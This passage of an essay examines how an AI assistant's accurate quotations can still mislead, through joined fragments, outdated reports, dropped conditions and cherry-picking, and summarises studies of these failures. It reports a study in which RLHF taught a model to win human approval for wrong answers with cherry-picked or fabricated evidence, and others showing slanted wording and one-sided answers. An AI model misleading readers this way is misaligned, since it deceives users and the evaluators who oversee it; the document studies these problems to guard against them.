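*Machine Bullshit* (2025), which sorts misleading model output into types, uses "paltering" for literally true statements made in order to mislead. An assistant can mislead readers in the same way without intending to, for example by picking the phrase that best matches the question.

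### Joined fragments and withdrawn reports

Suppose the assistant quotes the bridge report as saying "The bridge is safe … until the east bearing is replaced". Every word is in the report, in the same order. But the first half is about cars and the second is about lorries above 12 tonnes, and together they suggest that the bridge is safe now and will become unsafe after the repair. Exact matching rejects this quotation, but a program that matches the pieces separately, like the one in the clinical study, accepts it.

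A developer could allow an ellipsis only within a single sentence. That rule would block this quotation but not "It is not safe … until the east bearing is replaced", which leaves out the mention of lorries, so a reader would keep cars off the bridge too.

A complete sentence can mislead if its document is out of date. Suppose the assistant's collection still contains the 2019 report, with the sentence "The bridge is safe for all traffic". The inspectors meant exactly that in 2019, but the statement is withdrawn in the new report. The haulier could read the whole 2019 report without learning of the withdrawal.

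*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a true passage about the wrong time, place or entity misleads models. For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 when the passage gives the correct figure for 2016. The dataset has 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an option for "insufficient information". For comparison, every question also has a false passage that assigns the same wrong answer to the right year, place or entity. The test covered six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the table includes only questions that a model answered correctly without any passage.

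| Misleading passage | Models switched to the wrong answer, given only this passage | Same, with the right passage added |
|---|---|---|
| True, but about another time, place or entity | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| False, about the right one | 75.4% | 21.0% |

In the test, a true but inapplicable passage did little harm when the right passage was also present. That is encouraging for an assistant that has both bridge reports, but every passage in the test stated its own year or place. The sentence "The bridge is safe for all traffic" has no date, so a model that sees it next to the new report may treat it as a claim about the bridge today. It would then resemble the false passages in the test. With those, models chose the wrong answer in 38.1% of cases when the false passage came first and in 3.9% when the right passage came first.

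In a separate task on 200 of the questions, the models recognised only 62.4% of the true but inapplicable passages as being about something else. Even when they judged correctly, they still picked the wrong answer 20.3% of the time if they had only that passage. The models could answer all these questions from memory, whereas an assistant has no such knowledge of a local bridge.

When pieces of evidence conflict, models may also use the wrong cue to choose between them. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) reports that, in a synthetic test, models followed the most recent evidence more consistently than they followed explicit information about which source was reliable. This habit would help with the two bridge reports, but it could also lead a model to choose last week's forum post over an older inspection report.

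A forged report can also contain every quoted word. Comparing the quotation with the report can't expose the forgery, so the evaluator needs evidence of where the file came from, such as a copy on the council's own website or a digital signature.

### Words out of context

Two excerpts from the new report fail the third premise. "Safe for lorries above 12 tonnes" leaves out a "not", and "the bridge is safe for all traffic" presents the earlier inspectors' opinion as the current inspector's. An evaluator who reads only the quoted words will understand them but be misinformed.

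When a document sets out several views, it is easy to quote someone else's view as the author's. A court opinion, for example, often summarises the losing side's argument before rejecting it. A brief that quotes this summary as the court's ruling misstates the ruling, even if the case, page and wording are all correct.

Quotations in news headlines can mislead in the same way. Song, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, call a quotation "contextomized" if it uses words out of context in a way that changes the speaker's intention. They trained a model to represent quotations as lists of numbers, so that software can tell whether a headline's quotation matches the meaning of any quotation in the article. This suits headlines that distort a speaker's words, but it may work less well on "safe for lorries above 12 tonnes", which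 shares nearly all its words with the beginning of the sentence it misrepresents.

### Claims that go further than the words

The assistant can also quote a source fairly but claim more than the quotation supports. Suppose it tells the haulier to plan a permanent detour and quotes "It is not safe for lorries above 12 tonnes". The inspector's words are exact and current, but the report continues "until the east bearing is replaced". Without that condition, the haulier might keep paying for a detour long after the repair.

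Leaving out a critical condition is a common way to mislead with facts. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) finds that news previews, which pair a headline with a picture, can mislead this way even when they are factual. Two experts identified five recurring causes, and a model then assigned one to each preview. Missing background was the main cause, and a good correction often needed only the missing context.

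Models have difficulty detecting omissions. In *RCMN* (2026), a benchmark of misleading messages in public debate, models given only a claim and some context could often infer how readers would interpret a message. They were considerably less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when that depended on omitted information or displaced context. A support checker given only the haulier's quotation has a similar problem, because nothing in the quotation shows that the sentence continues.

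In legal citations, it is harder to check whether a case supports a claim than whether the case is quoted accurately. GPT-5 found 95.2% of the misquotations that Liu and colleagues had planted in court briefs, but 83.2% of the claims that misstated what a case decided. In one of these claims, a statement about "these rules" became a much broader one about "any private policies".

### GopherCite's supported but untrue answers

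Menick and colleagues measured the gap between support and truth by having people rate the same GopherCite answers to TruthfulQA questions twice. Raters first saw each answer with its quotation and judged whether it was plausible and supported. In a separate task, raters saw the answer without the quotation, next to TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was truthful and informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question. The table compares GopherCite (its best-scoring answer out of 16) with Gopher, the model it came from, which answered without quotations.

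| | Plausible and supported | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GopherCite | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |
| Gopher | not measured | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |

At least 36.9% of GopherCite's answers were plausible and supported but untrue, which is at least 62% of its plausible and supported answers. These minimums assume that every truthful answer was also plausible and supported. GopherCite was truthful less often than Gopher, but Gopher gave more uninformative answers, and the two were about equal on the combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness. The questions were designed to elicit false answers, so the gap between supported and truthful answers should be much smaller on ordinary questions.

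Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the drink that gives its slogan as "it gives you wings". Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of Guy Montag, the fireman in the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as plausible and supported, but not true.

Neither page contains an error. One reports an advertising slogan and the other the plot of a novel, but GopherCite left out that context and presented them as facts about the world. Both answers would probably have failed the "according to" test by Rashkin and colleagues, since the page on *Fahrenheit 451* describes only what firemen do in the story. The raters' comments suggest that they noticed the difference, but their training examples had not covered such cases.

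Menick and colleagues point out that there is no text to quote for some true answers. Requiring quotations can therefore favour a false answer over a true one that nobody has written down. If no web page states that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, a system that must support its answer with a quotation can hardly say so, but it can quote the slogan in support of the false answer. When a source does deny a myth, the system can quote it. Asked what percentage of the brain people typically use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it" and quoted an article that debunks the ten per cent myth. Menick and colleagues suggest letting the model also argue from common sense, but software can't check such an argument against a text.

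A source can also be wrong. If the inspector misjudged the bearing, then "It is not safe for lorries above 12 tonnes until the east bearing is replaced" is false, even though the quotation is complete, current and in context. Restricting a system to a list of trusted sources reduces such errors, but Menick and colleagues argue that no such list can solve the problem. Even good collections such as Wikipedia contain mistakes and bias, and no list covers every claim that people want to check. Agreement between several sources helps only if they are independent, and three websites may have copied the same press release.

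### One favourable sentence out of several

Suppose the assistant claims that the bridge is in good condition and quotes the inspector's sentence "The bridge is safe for cars". The quotation is complete, current and accurate, and it partly supports the claim. But the rest of the report describes a weight limit, a bearing that needs replacing and a finding that no longer stands. Menick and colleagues give a similar example from science, where a study may seem convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it.

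Adding more quotations doesn't help if the assistant chooses them. Suppose there are 20 inspection reports on the council's bridges, and five are favourable. If the haulier drew three at random, all three would be favourable only 0.9% of the time (5/20 × 4/19 × 3/18), so three favourable reports from a random draw would be good evidence that most of the bridges are sound. But an assistant looking for favourable reports will find three whether there are five or 15. To interpret the quotations, the haulier has to know how the assistant selected them.

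Models that have few facts to report rarely leave any out. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations 160 invented scenarios, each with three favourable and three adverse facts about a decision. A model wrote one neutral summary of the facts and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as a bank that wants customers to buy a product. The goal hardly affected which facts appeared. The summaries written for an institution contained 98.85% of the favourable facts and 98.52% of the adverse ones.

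The order and wording did change. The share of pairs in which the favourable fact came before the adverse one rose by 10.6 percentage points on average, a statistically significant rise for 11 of the 12 configurations. All 12 also shifted towards wording that favoured the institution, such as describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". The average shift was 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to one fact in five moving from neutral to favourable wording. The shifts were largest in media, workplace and finance scenarios and close to zero in law for most models.

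A model writing for the council could therefore tell the haulier that "lorries above 12 tonnes need only wait for one new bearing". This keeps the limit and the condition but makes them sound trivial. A model can do the same in the sentences it writes around a verbatim quotation. *JANUS* is less informative about selective quotation, because six short facts fit easily into a summary, while an assistant that quotes from a 100-page report has to leave nearly all of it out.

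Systems that search the web do leave out whole sides of a debate. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 168 questions on disputed subjects to public AI systems and counted an answer as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against. This standard is lenient, since a single opposing statement is enough to pass. Five "deep research" systems, which search repeatedly and write long reports, gave one-sided answers to between 54.7% and 94.8% of the questions. GPT-5's deep research mode had the lowest rate and also the most accurate citations of the five (79.1%), so a system can cite fairly accurately and still give one-sided answers most of the time.

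The wording of the questions explains part of this. One was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and a user who asks that is asking for one side's reasons. But a one-sided list of sources is most likely to mislead users who already lean one way. The systems date from August 2025, and newer ones may be more balanced.

People often fail to notice selective evidence, even with the source in front of them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same general method as GopherCite's, to train a small model to answer questions about QuALITY stories and argue for its answers. One version learned from a reward model based on human judgements collected by Khan and colleagues. Evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the full passage of about 5,000 tokens.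 They accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before this training and 65.1% after it, while the model's answers became hardly any more accurate.

According to the evaluators' feedback, the trained model defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or fabricated evidence, among other methods. A string check would have exposed the fabricated quotations but not the cherry-picked ones. The model is old and had 7 billion parameters, and developers of current systems may guard against this behavior. But training any system on the approval of hurried raters creates the same incentive.

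Model judges can wrongly pick a side even when they see evidence for both. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested judges on 150 claims that AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, labels as having conflicting evidence. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. They were given detailed instructions on when to choose "conflicting", including not to pick a side in such cases, and three examples. A panel of three judges still picked a side for 18.7% of the claims, and four newer models, each judging alone, did so for 21.3% to 48.0%.

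One of the claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel ruled that the evidence refuted the claim, with an average confidence of 0.96. Some judges recognised such conflicts when asked about them separately, two of them in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly picked a side. These rates depend on the dataset's labels, and Xu did not complete an independent check of those labels.

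None of these studies measures how often an assistant's verbatim quotations mislead readers. Measuring this would be slow, because people would have to read the whole source and judge whether each quotation gives a fair impression of it.

### Claims that no short quotation can settle

The truth of some claims depends on a whole body of text rather than any single passage. Menick and colleagues give two examples. One is that no US president was ever an AI researcher, and supporting this claim would require a list of every president's occupations. The other is that less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam".

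One quotation can refute a claim that something never happened, but no quotation can prove it. For a single document, a search is better evidence than a quotation. If the assistant tells the haulier that the report never mentions the west bearing, a program can search for "west" and find nothing, although the search would miss "the other bearing". For claims about the world, Menick and colleagues suggest debate, in which the claim stands if an opponent fails to find a counterexample. How much this proves depends on the opponent. Let p be the probability that the claim is true before the debate, and r the chance that the opponent finds a counterexample if there is one. If the opponent finds none, the probability becomes

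p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − r))

If p starts at 50%, it rises to 83% when an opponent with r = 80% fails to find a counterexample, and to 67% when an opponent with r = 50% fails. The formula assumes that the opponent never presents a false counterexample. A string check helps catch these, but it can't catch a genuine quotation about a different person with the same name.

Debate doesn't help much with statistics. If one side quotes ten plant articles that contain "foam" and the other quotes ten that don't, the judge learns nothing about what share of plant articles contain the word. Menick and colleagues write that such claims need stronger protocols. The obvious one is to have a program count the articles that contain the word, using a random sample if there are too many to search. If 48 of 400 randomly chosen articles contained it, the share would be 12%, plus or minus about three percentage points,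 which is clearly below 30%. Software has to draw the sample, because a model could pick articles without the word. The evaluator then checks the method and the count instead of a quotation.

Other conclusions depend on scattered evidence and on what the evaluator counts as evidence. Sarkar and colleagues imagine a user who reads a company's quarterly report and asks whether the company is doing well. The answer could rest on revenue growth, on phrases such as "strong performance", or on something else, and the report doesn't set a standard for choosing among them. Relevant passages may also be spread over several documents and conflict with each other. Sarkar and colleagues leave open whether a claim's support should be defined by one excerpt, a set of excerpts, or a structure that also records conflicts between excerpts.

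An assistant could state its standard and then list the passages on both sides. The haulier would see, for example, that the assistant judged the council's bridges by how quickly the council had repaired them. But the haulier would still have to trust that the list is complete, which is another claim that something doesn't exist. The sixth premise, that nothing left out outweighs the quoted words, always has this form. No number of quotations can prove it, so an evaluator can only judge how thorough the search was.

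### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to show more of the source around each quotation, although the missing words can always be further away.

Menick and colleagues place more hope in an opponent that quotes passages against the claim. As in the debate experiments, this depends on the honest side finding the decisive passage. Contentious claims are especially difficult, and Menick and colleagues warn that a system may present one view, or the majority's, as settled fact. An opponent can point out that people disagree, but the researchers expect the problem to also need dedicated study of its social side.

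A system can also decline to answer. When GopherCite declined the questions with the lowest reward-model scores, just under a third of the total, the share of remaining answers that were plausible and supported rose from 80% to 90% on factual questions and from 67% to 80% on the Reddit questions. But the score predicts whether raters will approve of an answer and its quotation, and raters marked the Red Bull answer as plausible and supported. Declining low-scoring answers may therefore do little to prevent false answers with convincing quotations.

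Telling models to ignore passages that don't apply can also make them answer fewer questions correctly. Wang and colleagues told their models to use a passage only if it applied to the question and otherwise to choose "insufficient information". When the models had only a true passage about the wrong time, place or entity, they then chose the wrong answer about half as often, mostly because they declined to answer instead. But accuracy fell even when the right passage was present, which a developer would hide by reporting only the drop in wrong answers.

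Xu tested several common fixes for judges that pick a side, including a panel vote, a confidence threshold and having the judge break the evidence down first. Each left many errors. Breaking the evidence down helped partly by labelling one-sided evidence as conflicting, which would make a well-founded warning to the haulier look doubtful.

Finally, a tool can also show readers how a source supports a claim. Sarkar and colleagues worry that readers who see the label "supported" may not ask this. A label such as "the inspector quoting a 2019 report" would prompt them to ask, but a model would have to write it and could get it wrong.

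### Which misuses each mechanism catches

The table shows how four mechanisms handle the misuses of the bridge report. "Caught" means the mechanism blocks the misuse or shows the reader the missing words whenever the software works. "Sometimes" means the result depends on where the missing text is, or on whether a person or model notices it. The third mechanism covers both a person who reads the surrounding sentences and a support checker that receives them, because both work from the same text.

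| Misuse | Exact match (mask or string check) | References to whole sentences | Reading the surrounding sentences | Opponent with the same documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut that drops "not": "safe for lorries above 12 tonnes" | missed: the words are one span | caught: the sentence contains "not" | sometimes: a person or checker can overlook it | sometimes: it has to quote the full sentence |
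| Omitted condition: "It is not safe for lorries above 12 tonnes" | missed: the words are one span | sometimes: caught here, but a condition can be in another sentence | sometimes: the condition may be pages away | sometimes: it has to find the condition |
| Joined passages: "The bridge is safe … until the east bearing is replaced" | caught, unless the program matches the pieces separately | caught: both sentences appear in full | sometimes: the display has to include the text between the pieces | sometimes: it has to quote the missing words |
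| Withdrawn finding, quoted from the 2019 report | missed: the words are in that report | missed: the sentence is complete | missed: the withdrawal is in another document | sometimes: it needs the new report and has to quote the withdrawal |
| Another party's words given as the author's: "the bridge is safe for all traffic" | missed: the program doesn't identify the speaker | sometimes: caught here, but another sentence may name the speaker | sometimes: the speaker's name may be pages away | sometimes: it has to find the passage that names the speaker |
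| One favourable sentence out of several: "The bridge is safe for cars" | missed: the words are one span | missed: the model chooses the sentence | sometimes: the unfavourable passages may be far away | sometimes: it has to find them |
| Accurate quotation of an inspector's mistake | missed: the program copies the mistake | missed: for the same reason | missed, unless the report contradicts itself | sometimes: only if another document contradicts the report |

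Nothing in the 2019 report shows that its finding no longer stands, so a developer needs a separate record of which documents are in force. The program can then refuse to quote a withdrawn report, or show the source's date and status next to every quotation. This takes little software, but someone has to update the record. If the council issues its new report on Monday and nobody marks the old one as withdrawn until Friday, the haulier can get the wrong answer all week, supported by a verified quotation.
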